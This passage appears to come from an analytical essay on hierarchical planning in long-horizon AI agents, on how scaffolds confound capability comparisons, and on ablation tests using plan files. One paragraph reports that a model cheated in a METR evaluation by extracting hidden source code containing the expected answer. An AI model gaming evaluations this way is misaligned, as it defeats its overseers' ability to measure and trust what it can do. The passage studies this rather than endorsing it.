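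On the other reading, a long task needs levels of subgoals, but they can be anywhere in the system. Similarly, a company can follow a five-year plan that no employee remembers in full. This reading fits better with the proofs about world models, which concern the policy of the whole agent, including any files it consults. An inspector who examines only the model's internal activity could therefore miss levels stored in the files, but the model may also have plans that it never writes down.

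But both readings assume that long tasks need levels. METR chooses each model's scaffold after a trial on a small set of tasks, and ReAct is one of the options. ReAct's basic design has no subgoal tree and no helpers, so any levels in the agent's plan would have to come from the model's weights or its own written reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use. None of these requires levels, although levels could contribute to any of them. The second reading is more plausible, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that levels are useful for long tasks.

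We also can't assume that behaviour seen inside a scaffold comes from the model itself. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes the scaffold's prompts can influence how often models cheat. Sol's estimated time horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

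Comparisons between agents in use have the same problem. The Salesforce agent succeeded with 2,215 GPU hours, while Epoch's two agents failed with 3,000 each. But the Salesforce agent had a published result to aim for and Epoch's had to invent something, so it would be wrong to credit the Salesforce scaffold for the difference. Even the improvement from 958 to 180 seconds has several possible causes, since the successful helper received better hypotheses as well as regular directives.

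To find out what a scaffold contributes, researchers would have to remove one component and run the same model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. They could also edit the plan file halfway through a job, for example by swapping two steps that can go in either order. If the agent follows the new order, it is using the file. If it keeps to the old order, it must be following a plan stored elsewhere, perhaps in its earlier reasoning. Deleting the file and all earlier mentions of the plan would test whether the model can work out a suitable plan again from the goal and the state of the work.
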